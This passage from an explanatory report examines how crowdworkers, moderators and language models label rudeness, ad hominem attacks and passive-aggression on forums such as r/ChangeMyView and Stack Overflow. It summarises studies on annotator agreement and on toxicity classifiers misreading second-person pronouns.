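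Calling a user a Marxist is a remark about a person, but so is calling someone a nurse. Annotators therefore cannot rely on the distinction between arguments and people, and have to decide whether the label is an insult. The moderator in *Venire* hesitated over this comment for that reason. Under the full guidance, a user may not apply an offensive label, even a true one, to someone who has not already used it for themselves. Moderators judge offensiveness by social norms and the context of the comment. They would still have to decide whether "Marxist" is offensive, but they would know to check whether the labelled user had claimed the term in an earlier comment.

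An insult to a group can also insult a person indirectly, as when someone tells a user with glasses that people who wear glasses are stupid. Rule 2 covers such a remark only if it is clearly aimed at the user, but calling the user's argument "moronic" probably breaks the rule even without clear aim at the user. The forum's moderators allow criticism of groups because they believe that users could otherwise discuss almost nothing of value, and because they do not want to choose which groups to protect. Banning "moronic" restricts debate much less than banning criticism of groups would.

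The full guidance applies the rule to conditional insults such as "If you don't agree with me you are stupid". This is formally a remark about everyone who disagrees, but the writer has defined that group to include the other user.

An accusation of bad faith is also about a person, but the forum bans it under Rule 3. The full guidance covers accusations such as calling someone a troll, and tells users to report their suspicions instead. Users may still make milder remarks about how someone argues, such as pointing out that they have moved the goalposts. The crowdworkers in *Venire* had only the guideline for Rule 2, which does not mention bad faith. If they saw "You're just trolling", they could reasonably have labelled it hostile, even though a moderator might have filed it under Rule 3.

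### Kinds of ad hominem argument

Philosophers have studied a related distinction for much longer. An ad hominem argument, from the Latin for "to the person", answers a claim by attacking the person who made it. Habernal and colleagues list five kinds that are common in the literature. Suppose a user argues that the government should ban petrol cars:

- An abusive ad hominem attacks the user's character: "You're an idiot, so why would anyone listen to you?"
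- A tu quoque ("you too") returns an accusation: "You made up figures in your last post as well."
- A circumstantial ad hominem accuses the user of hypocrisy: "You drive a petrol car yourself."
- A bias ad hominem alleges a hidden interest: "You own shares in a battery company."
- Guilt by association links the user to someone disreputable: "That's what the Marxists want."

Remarks like these are sometimes relevant. If the user cites emissions figures that anyone can check, owning battery shares does not make the figures wrong. But if the user asks to be trusted as an engineer, the user's expertise and financial interests are part of the evidence, and others may fairly question them. Similarly, hypocrisy does not show that a ban would be bad policy, but it would matter if the user had claimed that anyone can easily live without a petrol car.

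Another practice comment in *Venire* both gives a legitimate reason to discuss its writer and insults another user. The writer cites a law degree to support a claim about the meaning of "rights". A reply questioning whether the degree settles the matter would be about the person but still relevant. The writer also expresses surprise that the other user managed to create a Reddit account, and the moderators removed the comment for that insult to the user's intelligence.

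Whether a remark is relevant is therefore separate from whether it is rude, and Rule 2 concerns only rudeness. "Do you own shares in a battery company?" can be both relevant and polite, while "You're an idiot" is rude whether or not the writer offers it as a reason to reject a claim.

### What happens when researchers equate rudeness with a fallacy

Habernal and colleagues nevertheless treated violations of Rule 2 as equivalent to ad hominem fallacies. With Reddit's cooperation, they obtained all of r/ChangeMyView, including removed comments, and used the moderators' removals as labels. The data contained about 2 million posts in 780,000 threads, including 3,866 ad hominem arguments (0.2% of posts).

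Attacks rarely set off long exchanges of insults. Only 15% of ad hominem comments received another in reply, and in threads with exactly one ad hominem, it was the last comment in 48.6% of cases. The team relates this to the popular belief that people start attacking when they run out of arguments. But moderators removed these comments, which may have ended some of the conversations. About 66% of attackers had not taken part in the thread before.

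To check the labels, the team asked two groups of six crowdworkers to judge 100 comments without context. About half were Rule 2 removals. The others had broken a different rule or earned a delta, and the team chose them to resemble the removals in topic and length. A program combined each group's votes, and the two sets of combined labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. One group then judged another 452 comments, and its labels matched the moderators' in 87.8% of cases. The team also found 11 comments that it thought the moderators should have labelled ad hominem.

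These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. Combining six votes hides disagreement within each group, so two individual crowdworkers would probably have agreed less often. A comment that changed someone's mind is also unlikely to be a borderline insult. The team concluded from the high kappa that people need no context to recognise an ad hominem argument. That may be true of plain insults, but not of group insults.

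The team also tested the textbook categories by having sixteen crowdworkers classify each of 200 ad hominem arguments. 41% of the arguments fell into the abusive category. Agreement on most of the other categories was very low, partly because a long comment could mix several kinds of attack. So the team had seven crowdworkers mark the offending words in each of 400 arguments, and sorted the marked passages into new categories. The table shows the largest and several smaller ones that are close to the line between criticising an argument and attacking a person.

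| Category | Share of passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgar insult | 31.3% | Swearing at the other user |
| Insult to the user's literacy | 13.0% | "Reading comprehension is your friend" |
| Lack of skill in argument | 4.3% | "You're trash at debating." |
| Accusation of trolling | 3.9% | "You're just a dishonest troll" |
| Accusation of lying | 2.6% | "You are just a liar." |
| Accusation of ad hominem or another fallacy | 1.7% | "You started with a fallacy and then deflected." |

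The categories follow the forum's rules only loosely. Accusations of trolling belong under Rule 3, and under the full guidance, moderators do not remove a comment just for alleging a fallacy. A comment that alleges one may have broken Rule 2 in another sentence, or the crowdworkers may have marked legitimate criticism as an attack.

The larger problem is that rudeness and fallacy can occur separately. "Your figures stop in 1990, you idiot" is rude, but the writer rejects the argument because of its figures, not the other user's intelligence. "You own a house, so you would oppose rent control" uses a fact about a person to dismiss their view, but a moderator might not find it rude. The forum's guidance states that moderators do not remove comments for logical fallacies.

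The 0.2% is therefore the share of comments that moderators removed under Rule 2, and the share of ad hominem arguments could be much higher. Treating Rule 2 removals as ad hominem arguments may also explain part of why the textbook categories fitted so badly. Moderators enforcing a rule against rudeness mostly remove abuse, so a sample of their removals will contain few polite accusations of bias or hypocrisy. The team trained a classifier on these labels that was 81% accurate on a balanced sample, but it would be more useful for finding insults than bad reasoning.

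The team found many remarks about the debate itself in the comments that came before attacks. Users accused each other of not reading a comment, relying on fallacies or lacking evidence. Most of these remarks contained no profanity, and many were about how someone was arguing, which concerns partly the argument and partly the person. The team identified them by inspecting the words that a neural network relied on to predict attacks with 72% accuracy, so they are only clues to what provokes people.

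### Language models and the word "you"

Most of the attacks in the table contain "you" or "your", but so do many acceptable objections, such as "You're overlooking the cost." An annotator who treated these words as a sign of hostility would therefore label ordinary disagreement as hostile. Large language models make this mistake when they label comments for toxicity.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, label 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments dataset, using the same four-option question the crowd raters had answered. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its crowd raters had called it toxic or very toxic, and then measured how often Haiku flagged the rest.

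Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" or related word, such as "your" or "yourself", and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single crowd rater, measured against the majority of the other raters, flagged 6% and 10% respectively. The pattern persisted among comments of similar length, which matters because longer comments contain more pronouns and more opportunities to offend. It also persisted among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic or insulting, where Haiku flagged 8% and 43%.

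Comments that address someone may also be more argumentative, so Yue and Vance changed the pronouns. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". They then ran a larger test on replies that were at least two levels down in a thread and that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic. When a fixed rule replaced the second person with the third, the share of replies Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, and the share flagged by Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, fell from 33.6% to 21.9%.

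The effect also worked in reverse. When Yue and Vance changed "they" to "you" in similar replies that contained "they" but no "you", Haiku's flag rate rose from 9.8% to 14.6%. Replacing pronouns by rule can produce awkward sentences, so they also had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once in the second person and once in the third, keeping the meaning and tone the same. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the second-person versions and 18.1% of the third-person ones.

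Some of the extra flags may be correct. One comment that no rater called toxic reads "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Haiku flagged it, but did not flag the version with "they". Under Rule 2, both decisions could be right, because the original insults another user and the new version may insult someone outside the conversation. The crowd's labels are probably too lenient in cases like this, and the rewritten comments have no human labels. But flagging a recommendation to read an article is hard to defend.

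### How the error creates a false trend

Some researchers use toxicity labels to study whether conversations become more hostile as they continue. Yue and Vance measured how the share of toxic comments changed with each level of reply. It fell by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

This is because people address each other more often deep in a thread. A second-person word appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments at the top of a thread, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. Haiku therefore wrongly flagged more comments at the deeper levels, which looked like rising hostility. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the false rise disappeared. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, rewriting the pronouns removed 67% of the false rise for Haiku and 73% for Sonnet.

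A model's labels can agree reasonably well with people's and still create a false rise in toxicity with thread depth. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A model catches 80% of them, but also flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. Because harmless comments are 90% of the total, the measured toxicity rate rises by 0.9 points per level. The model's kappa would still be 0.58.

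The problem would affect ordinary studies. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's labels and the crowd's led to different conclusions in 70% to 100% of cases about whether toxicity rose, fell or did neither. Haiku also exaggerated how much more toxic long threads are than short ones, by a factor of nearly 13.

Haiku and Sonnet flagged far more comments than the crowd did, and that alone can distort a trend. Yue and Vance therefore compared seven models after setting each to flag about as many comments as the crowd. The table's second column shows each model's flag rate for non-toxic comments with at least four second-person words, divided by its rate for non-toxic comments with none. The third column shows how far the model's trend differed from the crowd's, in percentage points per level.

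| Model | Ratio of false flags | Error in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.3 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | +0.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.0 | +0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.6 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3 | +0.19 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 3.3 | +0.18 |

All seven models too often flagged comments with many second-person words, but Gemma's error in the trend was too small to distinguish from zero. The two Claude models agreed best with the crowd overall but had the largest errors in the trend, so a researcher who chose a model by its kappa would have picked one of the worst for estimating the trend. The five open models are small and fairly old, and the study did not include Anthropic's strongest models or commercial models from other companies.

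Yue and Vance recommend using a model's labels to choose which comments people should label, then estimating the trend from the human labels. In their simulations, about 1,000 well-chosen human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

### Whether better instructions help

The main question in the study defined toxicity but did not require Haiku to consider whether a comment criticised what someone had said or the person who said it. Yue and Vance tried adding instructions for news comments, but these did not work. When they told Haiku that addressing someone directly is not toxic in itself, and that it should judge what the comment says to or about them, the error in the trend grew by 0.26 points per level. Letting Haiku reason at length before it answered increased the error by 0.83 points.

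Context did not help either. Yue and Vance also showed the models the comment each reply was answering, since "you" might seem more aggressive in isolation than it is. Haiku's error among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. In exchanges where at least one of the two comments addressed someone, changing the pronouns in both removed only a quarter of the error, so Haiku was reacting to more than the word "you".

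For other sites, Yue and Vance compared the toxicity question with one written for each dataset. Two of these questions did separate criticism from attacks. The one for Reddit threads labelled for abuse excluded disagreement and criticism of ideas, and the one for Wikipedia's discussion pages excluded criticism of edits or arguments. The table shows, in percentage points, the rate at which Haiku flagged acceptable comments with a second-person word minus the rate for acceptable comments without one.

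| Comments | Toxicity question | Dataset's own question |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, labelled for abuse | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia, labelled for personal attacks | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Reddit, labelled for hate speech | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Gab, labelled for hate speech | 28.4 | 5.9 |

The gap roughly halved when the question separated criticism from attacks, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that distinction. The gap shrank even more on the two datasets where Haiku answered the hate-speech question, which does not mention criticism of arguments. This is partly because an insult can be toxic without being hate speech, so some of the extra flags under the toxicity question were correct. A narrower question may also make a model less likely to mistake addressing someone for attacking them. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most acceptable messages address the other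 party, a second-person word did not raise Haiku's false-positive rate.

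## Passive-aggression, condescension and sarcasm

In *Venire*, the guideline for Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView also covers comments that are "excessively passive-aggressive", even if they contain no overt insult. Its example is the claim that another user "lacks reading comprehension abilities". Koshy and colleagues wanted crowdworkers to apply a real rule that left room for disagreement, and they name excessive passive-aggression as something moderators have to use their judgement on.

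### How an implied insult works

In the *Venire* practice comment, the user with the law degree literally expresses only surprise that someone "managed to create a Reddit account". But readers know that creating an account is easy, and that people don't normally remark on easy tasks. They conclude that the writer thinks the other user is stupid, even though the writer never says so.

Because the insult is implied, the writer can deny it. "I never said you were stupid" would be true, but few people would accept it as a defence here, since the surprise has no other plausible purpose. "Did you read past the headline?" is much easier to defend, because the writer might really want to know. The more plausible the innocent explanation, the harder it is for an annotator to infer hostility.

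Crowdworkers saw two examples of indirect insults, both easier than the question about the headline. The practice comment also calls the other user's arguments "vapidly stupid", which probably breaks Rule 2 by itself, so a crowdworker could answer correctly without noticing the implied insult. The stock example, telling someone that they lack reading comprehension, is hardly indirect at all. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) point out in *ToxiREX* that people can be implicitly toxic either by plainly asserting something offensive in inoffensive words or by stating one thing while implying another. The stock example is a plain assertion, but most people would reserve "passive-aggressive" for implication.

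### Indirect hostility and bluntness

A comment's tone can be unpleasant for several different reasons, though people often call all such comments "passive-aggressive". The table shows invented replies to a user who argues that the government should ban petrol cars and misquotes a report in support.

| Kind of remark | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive-aggression | Expresses hostility indirectly, in a form that can be denied | "Some of us read the report before quoting it." |
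| Condescension | Talks down to the other user | "It's sweet that you're taking an interest in economics." |
| Dismissiveness | Rejects the argument without a good reason, or shuts the user out | "Nobody serious believes this. Moving on." |
| Sarcasm | Means something other than the literal words, usually to mock | "Yes, because bans have always worked so well." |
| Bluntness | Criticises without softening the criticism | "That figure is wrong. The report gives 12%." |

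*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) defines condescending, dismissive and sarcastic comments for the annotators of the Unhealthy Comments Corpus. A condescending comment assumes superiority and implies that other commenters are ignorant, childlike, naive or unintelligent. A dismissive comment rejects or ridicules another comment without good reason, or tries to push someone and their ideas out of the conversation. A sarcastic comment uses irony to mock or show contempt, or has an intended meaning that differs from the literal one.

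Because of that last alternative, a friendly joke can count as sarcastic. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate computer-generated humour, defines sarcasm more narrowly, requiring an aggressive tone and a speaker who intends to ridicule someone or something. Even under this definition, sarcasm doesn't always break Rule 2. The sarcastic reply in the table ridicules bans, whereas "Well done, you've solved economics" would ridicule the other user.

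Condescension need not be hostile. In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) describe it as a clash of assumptions in which the speaker presumes to have higher status than the listener and the listener disagrees. A sentence that is friendly between friends can therefore sound condescending when a customer says it to a shop assistant. Condescending remarks may contain praise, and people often make them without realising it. An annotator who thinks of passive-aggression as deliberate would have to leave an unintentional remark unlabelled, however much it annoyed the other user.

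Bluntness is the hardest to separate from the rest, because much of the difference depends on what the reader infers. *Stack Overflow's Welcome Wagon* (2018) gives typical comments, based on real ones, that the company's employees rated "unwelcoming". One begins "This error is self explanatory." This may be true, but it also suggests that the person asking should have understood the error. In another, the writer usefully points out that the posted code cannot produce the reported result, but then asks for "the real code", as if the person had posted a fake. The company didn't ask employees to distinguish bluntness from condescension. In *Rolling Out the Welcome Wagon June Update* (2018), it admitted that it had long struggled even to define condescension, snark and dismissiveness clearly.

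### What "excessively" could mean

The higher threshold for passive-aggression makes sense on a debate forum, where almost any correction can sound condescending to the person who made the mistake. Without it, moderators could justify removing much of the discussion.

But the guideline gives no measure of excess, which could depend on how bad the implied insult is, how often the writer makes such remarks in one comment, or how obvious the hostility is. A comment can rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, a single remark about someone's dead mother may be cruel but easy to deny, while five mild sneers in a row are obvious but not very hurtful. Since one hostile sentence can be enough to break Rule 2, the number of remarks probably isn't decisive.

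The three practice comments showed crowdworkers what was unacceptable, but included no passive-aggressive comment that the moderators had tolerated, so they did not show where the threshold lies. Two crowdworkers could therefore agree that a comment was passive-aggressive and agree on what it implied, but still label it differently. Trained moderators have similar doubts. One who tried out the *Venire* system described a borderline comment as "sort of rude, but not really".

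### Why include indirect hostility at all

A rule that covers only overt insults favours people who write well. Someone who belittles an opponent in elegant sentences may continue, while the opponent who finally answers "idiot" has their comment removed. Regular users would soon learn which words to avoid, but the forum wouldn't be any friendlier.

Data from Stack Overflow give some evidence of how much a narrow rule misses. Until mid-2018, the only relevant flag users could put on a comment was "offensive". Punyon and Montrose (2020), in *The Unfriendly Robot*, calculate that moderators accepted offensive flags on 0.105% of the comments posted between 2010 and 2018. When the company asked people to classify comments from random threads, the median rater from outside its staff called 3.5% of them unfriendly, about 33 times the share flagged as offensive and accepted by moderators.

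Some of this gap arises because the volunteers were told to look for unfriendliness, whereas visitors to the site are usually trying to fix a program. So Punyon and Montrose trained a classifier on past flags and had it propose new ones to the moderators. Moderators accepted 73% of the proposals from its second version, compared with 64% of the flags from users in the same period. With both sources combined, moderators confirmed 0.78% of comments as unfriendly. Users had been missing many unfriendly comments, although moderators accepted some proposals for reasons other than unfriendliness. The remaining gap, a factor of about 4.4, could mean either that the classifier still missed many comments or that the volunteers were stricter than the moderators.

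Removal records also give a distorted picture of what kinds of hostility are common. In the employees' ratings, 7.4% of comments were unwelcoming and 0.3% abusive. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) uses a collection of comments that Stack Overflow had deleted by 2020, and there the balance is reversed, with 108,473 "rude/offensive" comments and 28,030 "unfriendly/unwelcoming" ones. The unfriendly flag had existed only since August 2018, so comments of that kind had less time to accumulate. Still, a classifier trained on all these removals would mostly learn to recognise overt abuse.

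Classifiers trained on ordinary toxicity labels can miss indirect hostility. In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021) report that Perspective gave a joke about Jews and concentration camps a toxicity score of only 0.31. To collect better training data, they selected about 50,000 of the Civil Comments that raters had associated with attacks on identity groups but that Perspective had scored low. At least one of the original raters, but no more than 40%, had called each comment toxic. New annotators then labeled each comment as overtly offensive, covertly offensive or not offensive.

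The instructions defined covert offences as those involving words that might have hidden meanings or that members of some community might find derogatory. Annotators chose this category in 38.1% of their ratings, mostly because of humour or disguised spellings. Nario and colleagues had picked comments likely to contain covert toxicity, so this figure does not measure how common it is on news sites.

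The data helped the classifier only modestly. After training on the new labels, its average score for comments that most annotators had called covertly toxic rose from 0.21 to 0.44. Scores for harmless comments could also rise. A question about a wrestling hall of fame, for example, went from 0.02 to 0.29. The AUROC for covert toxicity was 0.59, little better than the 0.52 of a model trained only on ordinary toxicity labels. On a separate collection of posts containing subtle slights against groups, the new labels raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78.

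Most of this material would also fall outside Rule 2, because it targets groups rather than other users. To enforce the passive-aggression clause, a developer would need examples of people sneering at each other.

### The problem of intent

The main objection to the clause is that annotators have to guess what the writer meant, and research on sarcasm suggests that they guess badly. *iSarcasm* (2019) compares writers' labels for their own tweets with the majority label of three readers. Readers missed the sarcasm in 26 of the 87 tweets that were meant sarcastically (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets they judged sarcastic were sincere (45%). The readers did not agree well with each other either, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair.

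*Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) reports a similar mismatch in an older dataset. Annotators had labelled 509 tweets as not sarcastic, but 217 of them contained a tag that people use to mark their own sarcasm. The study recommends treating intended and perceived sarcasm as different things.

Readers who know nothing about a writer have to guess what the writer believes. Annotators of the Unhealthy Comments Corpus labelled the comment "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" sarcastic, with a confidence of 72%. They had to assume that nobody could seriously believe this. Price and colleagues had recruited them from ten countries, which did not include Iran or Turkey. The annotators were probably right, but the same reasoning would lead them to misread anyone who sincerely holds an opinion they find absurd, and r/ChangeMyView is a forum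 for people with such opinions.

Intent may not be the right test, though. An innocent remark can end a discussion if everyone takes it as a sneer, while an intended sneer does little harm if nobody notices it. Punyon and Montrose therefore set intent aside and look at the tone readers experience. They think most people who write unfriendly comments on Stack Overflow are earnestly trying to help. They also point out that the recipient may read a comment once or twice, but dozens or hundreds of others will read it later.

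This approach is unfair to a writer who meant no harm, but only slightly if the only consequence is that a comment is removed. Punyon and Montrose oppose suspending or banning people for unfriendly comments. On r/ChangeMyView, repeated removals typically lead to a ban, so there is more reason to consider what the writer meant.

Judging a comment by its effect also leaves open whose reaction counts. Of the 57 Stack Overflow employees who rated comments, four found none unwelcoming, while three found more than one in five unwelcoming. Stack Overflow (2018) later extended the exercise to moderators and other users, 525 people in all. Those who had volunteered because they wanted to make the site more welcoming found the lowest share of unwelcoming comments, and employees still found the highest. The company suggests that people become more sensitive to unwelcoming comments as they get more involved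 with the site. If so, a forum's moderators and newly hired crowdworkers may apply the same clause differently.

### Using replies and written implications

Wang and Potts avoided some of the guesswork by using the recipient's reaction. They searched Reddit for replies that quoted part of the previous comment and contained a word related to condescension, which produced about 66,000 pairs. Crowdworkers then judged whether each pair was a real case of condescension, since a reply can mention condescension without accusing anyone of it. The corpus contains 4,992 pairs labelled this way, 65.2% of them condescending. Wang and Potts also added random pairs whose replies contained no such word as further negative examples.

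An accusation of condescension is better evidence than an outsider's guess because the accuser took part in the conversation. But some people take offence easily, and others don't object when someone condescends to them. A random comment that drew no complaint is labelled negative but may still be condescending.

The corpus also shows that a sentence can be condescending because of what comes before it. A classifier did modestly better when it received the earlier part of the comment along with the quoted passage. With 20 negative examples for every condescending one, its macro-F1, an average that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.650 to 0.684. The classifier may have mistaken jokes for condescension, since it estimated the highest rate in r/funny among the communities that Wang and Potts highlight.

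Schouten and colleagues instead had annotators write down what a comment implied. Three annotators read each of just under 3,000 Reddit comments, in six languages, along with the surrounding thread. They first decided whether someone might see the comment as toxic and, if so, whether inappropriate words were the only problem. If they thought the problem went beyond the words, they described the main implication and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned and whether the writer was being sarcastic.

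In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainians think it's okay to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no insult, but the annotators took it to imply that Ukrainian refugees in Poland were behaving badly. Once an annotator has written down the implied meaning, others can see what the label refers to and dispute it.

Writing down what a comment implies would suit the passive-aggression clause. An annotator who reads "Did you read past the headline?" might write "You are too lazy to read an article before commenting on it", and then decide whether that is excessive. If the annotator couldn't name an implied insult, they would have good reason to treat the question as merely blunt. But Schouten and colleagues did not test whether this extra step improves agreement, and it takes much longer than ticking a box.

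It did help them interpret disagreements. They re-examined 47 English comments for which the annotators had agreed on the opening questions but often differed on the details of the implication. After the annotators corrected errors and accepted each other's answers where both were right, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for each question about the implication. Most of the other disagreements came from different but defensible readings. The annotators who had disagreed helped decide which readings were defensible, so they may have been generous to each other. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave roughly the same implication as at least one annotator for 23 of the 47 comments and found no implication in 14.

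### Agreement on indirect and overt hostility

If indirect hostility is so hard to judge, annotators should agree about it much less than about overt hostility. The Unhealthy Comments Corpus allows a fairly direct comparison because the same people answered questions about both. The 588 crowdworkers labelled 44,355 comments of at most 250 characters without seeing the article or other comments. Each comment received at least three judgements, and up to five if the first ones conflicted.

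To exclude careless annotators, Price and colleagues included one test comment with a clear answer in every batch of seven. They removed anyone whose accuracy on the tests fell below 78% and discarded all of that person's earlier labels. They weighted the remaining annotators' votes in proportion to accuracy.

The table shows how common each attribute was and how well annotators agreed. The last two columns compare how well a single annotator and BERT predicted the combined judgement of the other annotators. BERT is a language model from 2018 that the team trained on the corpus.

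| Attribute | Share of comments | Krippendorff's alpha | Annotator's AUROC | BERT's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic, insulting or trolling | 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Needlessly hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Condescending or patronising | 5.5% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Unfair generalisation | 2.0% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
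| No place in a healthy conversation | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Annotators agreed about condescension as well as they did about hostility, and only a little less about sarcasm and dismissiveness, partly because agreement about hostility was itself poor. The questions about hostility and antagonism also required annotators to judge need and intention, not just whether the comment contained an insult. Some annotators also made plain mistakes, and one comment that called someone ignorant and added a vulgar insult received the final label "not needlessly hostile".

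In preliminary tests, Price and colleagues found that more precise and comprehensive definitions improved neither agreement nor label quality. They got the best results by combining brief explanations with test comments that targeted common mistakes, such as treating polite disagreement as dismissive. A few well-chosen examples might therefore improve Rule 2 more than a fuller definition of "excessively" would.

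Price and colleagues also found that, among comments with at least one of the six attributes, the "unhealthy" label correlated with hostility and antagonism but hardly at all with condescension, dismissiveness or sarcasm. They infer that annotators accepted many such comments as part of a healthy conversation. But the correlations show only that condescending comments were about as likely to be labelled "unhealthy" as the other comments in that group. They don't show whether annotators considered condescending comments as harmless as comments with none of the attributes.

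Schouten and colleagues report a larger gap in agreement. Averaged over the six languages, Fleiss' kappa was 0.42 for whether a comment might be toxic and 0.41 for whether inappropriate words were its only problem, but 0.19 for whether it was sarcastic. The sarcasm figure is less reliable because it covers only the 19 to 62 comments per language in which all three annotators saw a toxic implication. Each annotator also answered the sarcasm question for the implication they had identified, and the three did not always identify the same one.

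Agreement in the condescension corpus was much higher, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.593. Its crowdworkers could read a reply complaining about the comment, which is a strong hint. Condescension was also more common in their examples, at nearly two-thirds, compared with about one in twenty comments in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus. Agreement coefficients tend to be lower for rare categories. At Stack Overflow, where employees rated comments as fine, unwelcoming or abusive, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39.

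None of these studies shows that people can judge indirect hostility reliably from the text alone. But removing the passive-aggression clause would not make Rule 2 easy to apply, because annotators also disagree about hostility in general.

### A worked example of widening a rule

The clause would change the data even if annotators agreed perfectly. Suppose moderators receive 1,000 reported comments, of which 300 contain an overt insult, 150 contain only passive-aggression, and 550 are harmless. Suppose also that a classifier flags exactly the 300 comments with overt insults.

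| What breaks the rule | Number of violations | Share of comments | Classifier's recall | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt insults only | 300 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Also half of the passive-aggressive comments | 375 | 37.5% | 80% | 92.5% |
| Also all of the passive-aggressive comments | 450 | 45% | 67% | 85% |

The same classifier, applied to the same comments, is perfect under the narrow rule but finds only two-thirds of the violations (300 / 450) under the widest one. The middle row shows the effect of the word "excessively". If annotators decide that half of the passive-aggressive comments are bad enough to count, the classifier's recall is 80%.

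Conversely, a classifier that was perfect under the widest rule would flag 450 comments, and 150 of those flags, or one in three, would be false positives on a forum that banned only overt insults.

Disagreement about the passive-aggression clause alone can lower an agreement coefficient considerably. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 comments, 150 of them passive-aggressive. Annotator A thinks that all 150 break the rule, annotator B thinks that none do, and they agree on every overt insult and harmless comment. Observed agreement is 0.85. A labels 45% of the comments as violations and B labels 30%, so chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

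A researcher comparing two forums could make a similar mistake if annotators used the narrow rule for one and the widest rule for the other. The second forum would appear to have 50% more hostile comments even if people on both behaved the same way.

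## How crowdworkers are taught to apply a rule

The crowdworkers in *Venire* had a few minutes to learn a rule that moderators learn largely from experience. Koshy and colleagues published the instructions, including the feedback on wrong answers, so readers can check what the workers were taught.

### The instructions in *Venire*

Koshy and colleagues first tested their system on Kumar and colleagues' general toxicity dataset, whose survey did not clearly define toxicity. They thought the vagueness might have inflated disagreement, so for a second test they wanted a rule that moderators enforce. The forum's detailed guidance made Rule 2 easy to explain, and its borderline cases gave the system disagreements to predict. Moderators also need to read relatively little of a thread to apply it, which kept the task manageable.

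Workers first read a content warning and a short introduction that told them to act as moderators of r/ChangeMyView. They saw a sample post arguing that Taylor Swift is an average musician, and a reply that had earned a delta. They also learned that the forum allows offensive opinions. Without this explanation, some would probably have marked repellent views as violations even when the comment insulted nobody.

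The condensed guideline came next, followed by three practice comments from the forum. Workers marked each comment as a violation or not, then read what the moderators had decided and why. Workers who had disagreed had to change their answer to match the moderators' before continuing. They could reopen the guideline at any time while labelling, and each later session began with a refresher.

### What the practice comments teach

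In the first practice comment, one user calls another an idiot and then argues that any being that can feel pain is not an object. The moderators removed the comment, and the only explanation given is that "idiot" is clearly rude. An attentive worker could also learn that a relevant argument does not excuse an insult.

The explanation for the second comment, by the user with the law degree, teaches workers to consider what a comment implies by identifying the surprise about the Reddit account as an insult. But anyone who reacted only to "vapidly stupid" got the same "Good job!"

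Of the three comments, the moderators left up only the third, which calls a user's statements misogynistic. Koshy and colleagues say they chose short, straightforward cases, yet they call this one borderline in their explanation. Workers who had marked it as a violation still had to change their answer.

### Treating moderators' decisions as correct

In the guideline, workers are told to use their best judgement, advised that people will interpret some comments differently, and warned of quality checks. During practice, however, only the moderators' answer was acceptable, so workers could reasonably reach different conclusions about what their job was.

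Suppose two workers both think "Marxist" is a harmless label but suspect the moderators would remove the comment. One marks a violation because she is trying to predict the moderators' decision, while the other relies on her own judgement and marks none. They agree about the comment and how moderators would treat it, but the dataset records a disagreement about Rule 2.

Treating the moderators' decisions as correct makes sense because they wrote the full guidance and have the authority to interpret it. A worker who follows a personal idea of rudeness is not really applying the forum's rule. But a decision in the log usually comes from one moderator, and others might have decided a borderline case differently. Some workers may therefore have had to "correct" an answer that other moderators would have given.

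### Longer training and pass marks

Social scientists usually train annotators more thoroughly. According to *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a study of how researchers report on human-labelled data, annotators typically receive interactive feedback while learning a labelling scheme, and the team sometimes revises the scheme in response to the first round. Several annotators then label some of the same items throughout the project so that the team can measure their agreement. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of hate speech on Twitter, each of the 36 annotators labelled 100 posts as training.

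Many crowdsourcing projects can't afford this, but they can require workers to pass a test. *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowdworkers argue about the right answer to a question, first gave workers instructions and one sample problem, which they could attempt repeatedly. Many workers did not understand the instructions, so *Cicero* added a quiz with feedback. Workers who scored too low had to retake it, up to a limited number of times. Nobody could fail the practice stage in *Venire*, because a worker who got all three comments wrong only had to change the answers.

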